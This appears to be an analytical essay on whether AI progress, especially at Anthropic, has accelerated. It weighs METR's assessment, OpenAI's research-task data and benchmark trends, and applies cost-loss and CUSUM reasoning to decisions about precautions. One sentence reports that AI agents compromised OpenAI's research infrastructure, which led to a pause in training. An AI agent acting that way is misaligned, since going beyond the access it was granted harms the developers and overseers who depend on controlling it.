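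Ridicule of such extrapolations can also go too far. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus says that a forecast of $2 trillion in revenue for Anthropic in 2030 commits the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the mistake of extending a newborn's early weight gain to adulthood. But growing from $9 billion to $2 trillion takes about threefold growth a year, which is less than a third of Anthropic's longer trend and at the bottom of OpenAI's range, so the forecast already assumes a severe slowdown. It may well be wrong, since $2 trillion is nearly three times the annual sales of Walmart or Amazon, but the case against it has to be about how large the market for AI can become.

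### Real work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues against the steep forecasts using data from inside two AI companies. He says forecasters built their models without data on real work and should rely on such data now that they exist. At OpenAI, AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

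The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is partly extrapolated. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours. For later models, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the ECI. His ratios imply about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's. If both models had matched Mythos Preview's four hours, the gaps would still be 15-fold and 27-fold, so the rule of thumb doesn't create the gap.

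Much of this gap is to be expected given METR's own caveats. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

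METR's results of 20 November fit Naam's explanation that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Hanania used Naam's chart in a dispute with a critic who had cited METR's series and the ECI as evidence that very advanced AI was close.

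### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI agent to judge whether its researchers' requests to coding agents had succeeded and how long a person would have needed for each task, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figures suggest that the system needed a good deal of supervision.

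The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts tasks that agents completed on their own. Its method differs from the earlier paper's, so the two sets of figures do not form one series. From March to October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These four numbers are enough for a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. The table takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month:

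| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 50% success grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark series, which doubles in a little over four months, but the length at 80% success hardly grew. The two trends differ because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Naam's conclusion that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its benchmark results therefore depends on the success rate he chose.

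There are good reasons to choose 80%, since someone who hands over a task wants it done more than half the time. Marcus considers 50% a low bar and asks for results at 95% or 99%. But the 80% length is harder to estimate than the 50% length. If agents had completed 31% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% length in the table would be 32 minutes and its doubling time about five months. The worse result on long tasks would have increased the 80% length because of an oddity in the fitted curve, which also affected METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. The 50% length would have changed by only ten minutes. OpenAI also has results for shorter tasks, which determine the 80% length better than this calculation can.

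A bigger problem is that Naam's claim of slower growth covers only June to October, which gives at most five monthly values. At METR's pace, time horizons grow by 0.93 doublings in four months. Even if the length of real tasks had not grown at all, five values could show a difference from that pace only if their typical deviation from their own trend was less than 17%. On the October curve, an error of under two percentage points in the success rate is enough to cause a deviation that large. In its September charts, OpenAI left out data points based on fewer than 50 sessions. With exactly 50 sessions and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone produces a typical error of almost six percentage points. The short tasks probably have many more sessions than that, but sampling is not the only source of error.

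Those months were also unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. From 7 August, researchers could run the Astra model only in more secure environments. Meanwhile, the median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 in late August. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400.

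People who use agents sixteen times as much as before are unlikely to give them the same mix of work. In November the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the work to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

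That warning supports Naam if researchers have been delegating easier work. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the agents have improved more than the success rates indicate. METR's developers distorted a measurement in a similar way by withholding tasks, and OpenAI's researchers are also free to change which jobs they delegate. Scores on a fixed set of tests avoid this problem, but they don't measure real work. OpenAI's index of public and internal benchmarks has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index.

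Naam's evidence for a large gap is therefore much better than his evidence that the gap is growing. Even a constant gap matters. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 22 months at METR's pace, so a forecaster who treats benchmark time horizons as the length of real research tasks will expect each milestone almost two years too early. If the gap is growing, forecasts made further ahead will be off by more. OpenAI could help settle whether it is growing by publishing monthly results for a fixed mix of tasks, all scored in the same way. Naam's five months of data are barely enough to test for growth, but the same test on a full year of such figures could tolerate about six times as much noise.

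## Whether Anthropic's progress sped up in 2025–2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and forecasters have argued since then about whether the company's progress has sped up. The dispute began with a single score and now covers about a year of data, some of it from models that Anthropic has not released.

Until that spring, Claude models' scores on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, had risen in an almost straight line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier pace of 15 or 16 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months, but it took two. Todd also estimated six months of progress in two, or in three counting to the model's full release.

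The size of the speed-up depended on where Anthropic put the breakpoint in its trend line. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. Only Mythos Preview came after the later breakpoint, so the steeper slope depended on one score and a two-month gap. Forecasting AI Futures assumed a threefold speed-up, roughly the middle of the range, and calculated that, at that rate, AI could do five-year tasks by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely and warned against putting much confidence in any extrapolation from so little data.

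Mythos Preview looked ordinary on Epoch's public index. Ramez Naam converted its AECI score to that index and got about 161, which Todd heard was probably slightly too high. Epoch's September trend line puts the top score at about 160 on that date. The two charts are consistent because both use Anthropic's scores, as a reader of Todd's article pointed out, but they compare the model with different ones. Claude models had been well below OpenAI's on the index, and Mythos Preview moved Anthropic narrowly ahead, so its score was a large gain for Anthropic but a normal one for the industry.

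Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's conversion was meaningful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, accepted the conversion but argued that a forecast for Claude should start from earlier Claude models. He reasoned that whatever made those models underperform on the index should have held Mythos Preview back too, so he counted its catching up as a break in the trend.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model. It scored about one point above the company's old trend line, within the usual error. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the same line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend at the line's slope of 13.6 points a year.

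### Todd's explanations and indicators

Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview:

- It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might simply have caught up after lagging on the index.
- Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large.
- AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case scores on such tasks would keep accelerating.
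- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

He found the fluke and the larger training run most plausible. After a fluke, later models' scores should return to the old trend line. After a single large increase in compute, they should stay above the line but run parallel to it. The other two explanations imply a gap that keeps widening.

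Todd also named five things to watch over the next three months, which makes his article unusually easy to check. One was Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, which he expected to be about six hours if the model really represented six months of progress in two. METR's chart gives four hours. That is below his mark but still two doublings above the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6, whereas METR's 131-day doubling time would have produced only half a doubling in two months. (His figure for Opus 4.6 seems to predate METR's March correction, so the real gain may have been smaller.)

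Another was whether the next one or two big releases would be above the ECI trend. Opus 4.7 was on Anthropic's trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, almost exactly on the public line that Epoch later fitted, though Epoch included Fable 5 in the fit. So within Todd's three months the answer was no. Later record scores were above the line, by two points in October and six in November.

He also hoped for better estimates of AI uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output. Several appeared, but they differ widely.

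The last two indicators, revenue and compute prices, were unlikely to settle the matter. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $30 billion in early April. At its longer-term growth rate of tenfold a year, it would not have reached that level until July. But this was the same burst of growth that had prompted Todd's question, and whether it lasts will be clear only later in the year. The price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year. Todd acknowledged that the popularity of coding agents might explain the rise, so a further increase could have come from ordinary demand rather than faster research.

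By July, a forecaster relying on Todd's indicators would not have had enough evidence to conclude that Anthropic had sped up, because the time horizon was somewhat ambiguous and the two releases were close to trend.

### The later estimates

Anthropic and METR kept re-estimating the speed-up as new models arrived:

| When | Where the estimate comes from | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on the breakpoint |
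| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 times in public; 1.97 by METR's calculation from private figures |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

Mowshowitz reports the figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The August figures come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public report, Anthropic called AI's effect on its research substantial but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

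The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence that the acceleration itself was growing, because all three figures fall within METR's interval and come from overlapping sets of models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the last increase came from adding unreleased models.

The lower of the two April estimates has held up much better. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a slope of 28.8 points a year, and METR's slope for the whole year to October 2026 is about 29. The close match is partly luck, since Anthropic may have rescaled the index in between. Still, the breakpoint with two later models gave roughly the right pace seven months early, while the one with a single later model gave more than twice that pace.

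### How METR made its estimate

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw Anthropic's measures of progress in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and reinforcement learning. They did not test the unreleased models themselves, so the assessment depends on scores that Anthropic supplied.

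METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The public part of the analysis uses the AECI. METR found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before. Progress was about 15 points a year at the old pace and about 29 points in the year to October 2026. According to METR, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

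METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Companies usually start using a model internally before they launch it, so this method could place the newest points a few weeks too early relative to models dated by their launch. The effect would be small, because moving the last model in a twelve-month window by one month changes the slope between the first and last models by about 9%, and METR's estimate is a 90% increase.

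The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter more. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The distribution matters because the same gap in raw scores means a larger gain in capability if the questions separating two models span a wider range of difficulty. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer questions are left to measure the gap between the best models.

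Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost all of METR's variations still gave a speed-up of around 2x. An estimate that included all developers' models gave 1.4x. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gives an overall judgement, with a wider range than the interval from the index. METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team held this view, but some disagreed. The range reflects the private evidence and the doubts about method that the statistical interval leaves out. It also concerns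 capability on well-specified tasks in general, which the AECI measures only indirectly.

If one accepts the standard version of the index, the speed-up is clear, because even the bottom of the interval is well above 1. The lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no change. The private evidence and the agreement of most variations make a figure near 2 more likely than one near 1.1, but by less than the published interval suggests.

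### A jump or a steeper slope

Part of the measured speed-up may be a single jump. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports that Ord estimated progress apart from that gain to be only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this fit the data quite well.

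A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that the old pace of 15 points a year never changed, but that every model from April 2026 onwards scored 5.8 points higher than it otherwise would have. Because a bent line cannot represent a jump, fitting one to a year of evenly spaced models after October 2025 makes the later part steeper instead. The jump adds about 6.5 points a year to the slope, and the estimated ratio is 1.4 even though the pace is the same as before. A jump of this size would thus account for nearly half of METR's measured increase and leave a ratio of about 1.5. (The effect is smaller if the fit includes models like Opus 4.7 that did not share the jump.)

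METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump alone, and neither Ord nor dprkay disputes that some acceleration remains. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair defense of METR, but people who have only the public evidence could still reasonably estimate 1.4, 1.6 or 1.9.

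### The comparison with OpenAI

Epoch's public index offers a check that does not depend on Anthropic's scores. On 17 November Hong, at Epoch AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174. The table compares each company's average pace before and after a model from the second half of 2025 that scored 150:

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year | Ratio |
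|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) to Claude Opus 4.5 (150) | 14 | Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 (174) | 25 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (137) to GPT-5 (150) | 15 | GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra (about 174) | 19 | 1.3 |

Anthropic's ratio is close to METR's even though it was calculated without internal models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks, though, because each pace depends on two scores and Epoch changed its method between the older and newer ones. If every score has a standard error of two points, Anthropic's change of pace is about 2.6 standard errors and OpenAI's is 0.9. Both are below the threshold of about 3 that applies when someone picks the date of the change after seeing the data.

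The table is also relevant to whether Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR lists as one way its estimate could be too high. If the company's normal pace on the AECI were 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.6. On the public index, however, Anthropic's earlier pace was almost the same as OpenAI's, although its scores were lower.

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that the companies had sped up at different times. He argued that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, caused by the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. On his account, each company had sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration, the frontier as a whole should by now be moving four times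 as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. He suggested that Anthropic's acceleration had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning, but came a year later.

The public scores fit this account fairly well. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, but OpenAI's pace has risen much less than Anthropic's. The heaviest use may be too recent to have affected OpenAI's released models, since its median researcher's daily use grew sixteenfold between July and October 2026. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. If agents are the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI should speed up noticeably in its next few releases. If it does not, nostalgebraist's explanation will look considerably more plausible.

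### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A change of slope can be real whatever caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. Anthropic uses more compute each year, but METR found that this growth had not sped up. This counts against a simple version of Todd's second explanation, but it does not exclude a one-time gain from training a larger model, because a company can put more of its compute into a single model without increasing its total any faster.

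METR's best guess is that AI accounts for most of the present speed-up, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without help from AI. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Progress seems to have sped up around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code for hours on its own. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. One researcher described finding promising directions because people could now try ten ideas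 at once. METR concluded that AI was still helping mainly as an assistant, with early signs of more independent work.

Mythos Preview does not fit this explanation. Anthropic interviewed the people who had worked on it and confidently attributed the identifiable gains to human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. So Todd was right to doubt that AI-assisted research had caused the jump in April, even if METR is right that AI causes most of the speed-up now. METR's 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. For both claims to be true, AI's contribution must have grown quickly within a few months, but there are too few public scores to show whether it did.

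METR's conclusion also makes it harder to call Mythos Preview a fluke, since the later internal models stayed on the steeper trend. The catching-up half of that explanation is still possible, because including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Nobody has directly tested the idea that AI was learning general skills for long tasks. METR's observation that mathematics scores have not sped up much may support it, because general progress should have raised those scores too, but the saturation of mathematics tests could produce the same pattern.

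### What researchers' productivity implies

Anthropic's employees give much larger numbers for their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is different from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

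Even accurate answers would need converting into a pace of progress. Research also requires compute for experiments, and a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast still waits for the results. A simple formula for the relation is

s = u^a

Here u is the uplift in researchers' output, s is the resulting speed-up in AI progress, and a is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 would mean that progress depends only on researchers' output. Forecasters' published examples imply values for a. Todd's calculation in the spring converted an uplift of 1.6 into a speed-up of 1.2, and Greenblatt converted 4 into 1.75. Both imply an a of about 0.4. Anthropic estimated that a speed-up of 2 would require an uplift of roughly 40, ten times what its staff then reported, which implies an a of about 0.19.

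| Uplift in researchers' output | Speed-up if a is 0.4 | Speed-up if a is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt's estimate for spring 2026) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 (Slack polls, October 2026) | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate, but they would also fit much smaller or larger ones. If METR's central guesses are right, AI's share of the speed-up is a factor of 1.8. To produce that, researchers' output would have to be about 4 times as high at the larger value of a and 22 times as high at the smaller one.

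Productivity can also be estimated by counting code instead of asking people. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), of METR, used the figure to calculate the uplift in researchers' total output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that coding was only part of the job, and every economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. By the formula above, an uplift of 2 would make progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, so his lower bound is compatible with AI having a modest effect on progress.

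Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After reading METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. Forecasters like him had predicted progress from uplift, while METR based its estimate on progress that had already happened. METR's measured result seems more trustworthy than a prediction, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the progress came from AI.

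### What outsiders can check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions and describe some of them in general terms.

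Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that concern METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Since then, according to Rodriguez, the company has stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed the threshold of two years' progress in one year, a claim based partly on what it expects from its next models.

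Because of the redactions, outsiders can check only one of the two parts of METR's conclusion. They can test whether Anthropic sped up by redrawing the AECI chart and comparing it with Epoch's public scores. To check the 80% figure, they would need to know how much the company's algorithms had improved, when they improved and which improvements came from AI. METR's independence and access make its judgement worth taking seriously, but even those who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret it in several ways. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and notes that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises their redactions.

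More disclosure would not resolve every doubt. The AECI consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. OpenAI's records of real research tasks showed steady growth at a 50% success rate but very little at 80%. METR replies that the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. It gives the example of mathematics, where models have begun to solve famous open problems although their benchmark scores have not risen unusually fast. This example shows that benchmarks can err in either direction, but it doesn't show that the rest of Anthropic's work has doubled in pace.

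### What the cause would add to a forecast

The slope was measured over the past year, and each explanation for it leads to a different forecast. The table starts in October 2026 and uses 15 points a year for the old pace and 29 for the new one. The last row assumes, only for illustration, that AI-assisted research keeps doubling the pace each year.

| Explanation | AECI gain after 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
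|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gains, then the old pace | 8 | 15 | 30 |
| A jump plus a slope 1.5 times as steep | 11 | 23 | 45 |
| Better training methods that sustain the new pace | 15 | 29 | 58 |
| AI research that keeps speeding up | 17 | 42 | 125 |

A forecaster who knew the cause could choose a row now. Without that knowledge, forecasters will have to wait for the next models' scores, which will distinguish some of these cases much sooner than others. By April 2027, a return to the old pace would leave scores about seven points below a continuation of the new one, which is more than the usual scatter in record-setting models' scores. Steady fast progress and progress that keeps accelerating would differ by only two or three points by then, too little to tell them apart. After a year, they would differ by 13 points.

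METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which counts against an early return to the old pace. But METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. Some growth rates had also risen further shortly before the assessment ended. This would be expected if AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, but a few months of higher growth could have other causes.

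## When a trend is reliable enough to act on

Anthropic has to decide how closely to guard and monitor its models before it knows for certain how fast it is progressing. People face the same problem when frost is possible, and meteorologists advise them using a simple rule for when an uncertain forecast justifies a precaution.

### The cost-loss rule

A fruit grower hears that there may be frost tonight. Heating the orchard costs C, say $2,000, and would save a crop worth L, say $20,000. With the heaters on, the night costs the grower C whatever the weather does. With the heaters off, it costs L if there is frost and nothing otherwise, which averages pL when the probability of frost is p. Heating is the cheaper choice when

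C < pL, or p > C/L

This grower should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. A neighbour whose heaters cost $12,000 to run should light them only when the chance is above 60%. A yes-or-no forecast can't serve both growers, and in 1952 the meteorologist J. C. Thompson used this kind of reasoning to argue against such forecasts.

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the heaters save half the crop, L is $10,000 and the first grower's cut-off doubles to 20%. The rule minimises the average cost, which suits a grower who can absorb the loss from a frost. If one frost would bankrupt a grower, they should act at a lower probability.

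A significance test at the 5% level doesn't give p, and its threshold doesn't depend on C or L. In the nine-model comparison, the test detected a 75% rise in pace about 40% of the time. If a forecaster had given such a rise a 30% chance before seeing the data, a significant result would raise that to 77%, and a non-significant one would lower it only to 21%. A precaution with a C/L of 0.1 is worth taking after either result, and one with a C/L of 0.8 is worth taking after neither, so the test wouldn't change either decision.

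### METR's estimate as a probability

Suppose a company wants to take a precaution if its pace of progress has at least doubled. From Anthropic's benchmark scores, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends further up than down, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, is a reasonable rough description. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.41 and 1.03. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, which makes the standard deviation 0.16. With the median at 1.9,

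P(ratio ≥ 2) = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.9)/0.16) = 1 − Φ(0.32) = 0.37

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance that the pace has really doubled is therefore a little under 0.4. If L is 100, going without the precaution has an expected cost of 37. A precaution that costs 20 is worth taking and one that costs 60 is not.

This calculation treats a confidence interval as a description of what someone should believe, which is reasonable only for someone with no prior opinion about the ratio. A forecaster who has seen many apparent doublings fade should start lower. The lognormal curve is also an imperfect fit, because 1.9 is below the middle of METR's interval even on a logarithmic scale. Centring the curve on that middle value, 2.05, raises the probability to 0.56.

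The more serious assumption is that errors in the scores are the only source of doubt. If part of the speed-up was a single jump at Mythos, the lasting ratio may be about 1.5, and the chance that it is really 2 or more drops to about 4%. Giving that explanation a quarter of the weight puts the overall probability at 29%, and giving it half puts it at 20%. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the private evidence, centres on a ratio of about 2, which implies a probability near 50%. The precaution that costs 60 fails at all three probabilities, and the one that costs 20 passes or breaks even at all three. The one that costs 40 passes only on METR's judgement.

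The 0.37 is also the probability of a fast pace, not of a disaster, so L has to be the average avoidable loss to a company that is unprepared for a doubled pace. If a doubled pace would lead to a disaster costing 100 only one time in ten, L is 10, and even the cheaper precaution isn't worth its cost.

### What three more months would buy

The company could also wait for more scores. The standard error of a slope falls roughly with the length of the window to the power 1.5, so extending the recent window from 12 months to 15 would cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 at best. (Part of the uncertainty comes from the older models, which three more months would not change.)

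With that much new data, the probability of a doubling would have about a one-in-three chance of falling below 0.2, in which case the company could skip the precaution that costs 20. Waiting would reduce the expected cost from 20 to about 16 if nothing went wrong in the meantime. But if the pace has doubled, some of the avoidable loss may come during the three-month wait, and waiting saves nothing if more than about a ninth of the loss would come then.

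The company loses nothing by waiting to decide on the precaution that costs 60, because it would not take that precaution today. There is about a one-in-four chance that the new data would raise the probability above 0.6 and lead the company to take it.

A company needs less evidence to start a precaution if it can drop it at any time. Suppose the expensive precaution costs 5 for the coming quarter, and a fifth of the loss would fall in that quarter. The expected loss it prevents is 0.37 × 20, or about 7.5, so it is worth taking for three months and then reconsidering, even though committing to the full 60 is not. But some losses are permanent, such as the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). Nobody can take the weights back after a thief has copied them, which is a reason to improve security before the evidence is complete.

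Anthropic's latest precautions are mostly reversible. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, though it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. At 29 points a year on the AECI, a delay of exactly six weeks would set Anthropic back a little over three points at most, and a longer delay would set it back further.

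Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this, since nobody else saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Because the precaution is reversible, the company can start it on thin evidence, but can also end it on thin evidence and by its own judgement alone.

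### An alarm that runs continuously

In practice a company faces this decision again after every release, and repeating an ordinary test each time produces too many false alarms. Factories have the same problem when they inspect batch after batch of a product. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

Here zₙ is how many standard deviations the newest score is above the old trend line, and k is an allowance, often 0.5, that the chart subtracts each time. S grows over a run of high scores and falls back towards zero when scores are near the old trend. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a chosen level, h.

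The table shows how this works in the earlier example, in which a model comes out every six weeks, the typical miss is 0.5 doublings, and the doubling time drops from seven months to four. The false-alarm figures come from a standard approximation. The delays are for the case where the new scores fall exactly on the new trend.

| Alarm level h | Average time between false alarms | Delay after a real change |
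|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 15 years | 9 months |
| 4 | 42 years | 10.5 months |

Each step up in the alarm level cuts false alarms to about a third and delays a true alarm by one more model. A company that can respond with an easy precaution should choose a low level, and one whose only response is to stop development should choose a high one. A company could also use both levels, with the lower alarm triggering better logging and the higher one triggering the pause.

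Epoch AI's September trend line provides a small test. The record was about two points above the line in October and six points above it in November, when Fable 5.2 came out. Epoch's prediction interval implies a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so S rises to 0.2 and then to 1.9, which triggers an alarm at level 1 but not quite at level 2. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record eight days later. Counting it would raise S to 3.4, although strictly it didn't set a new record.

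These error rates are optimistic, because the chart takes the old trend as known and the errors as independent.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a rule that depends directly on a measured trend. A company reaches the policy's threshold for automated research and development if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

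Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Second, it must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to causes such as more staff or compute, so that a continuing trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

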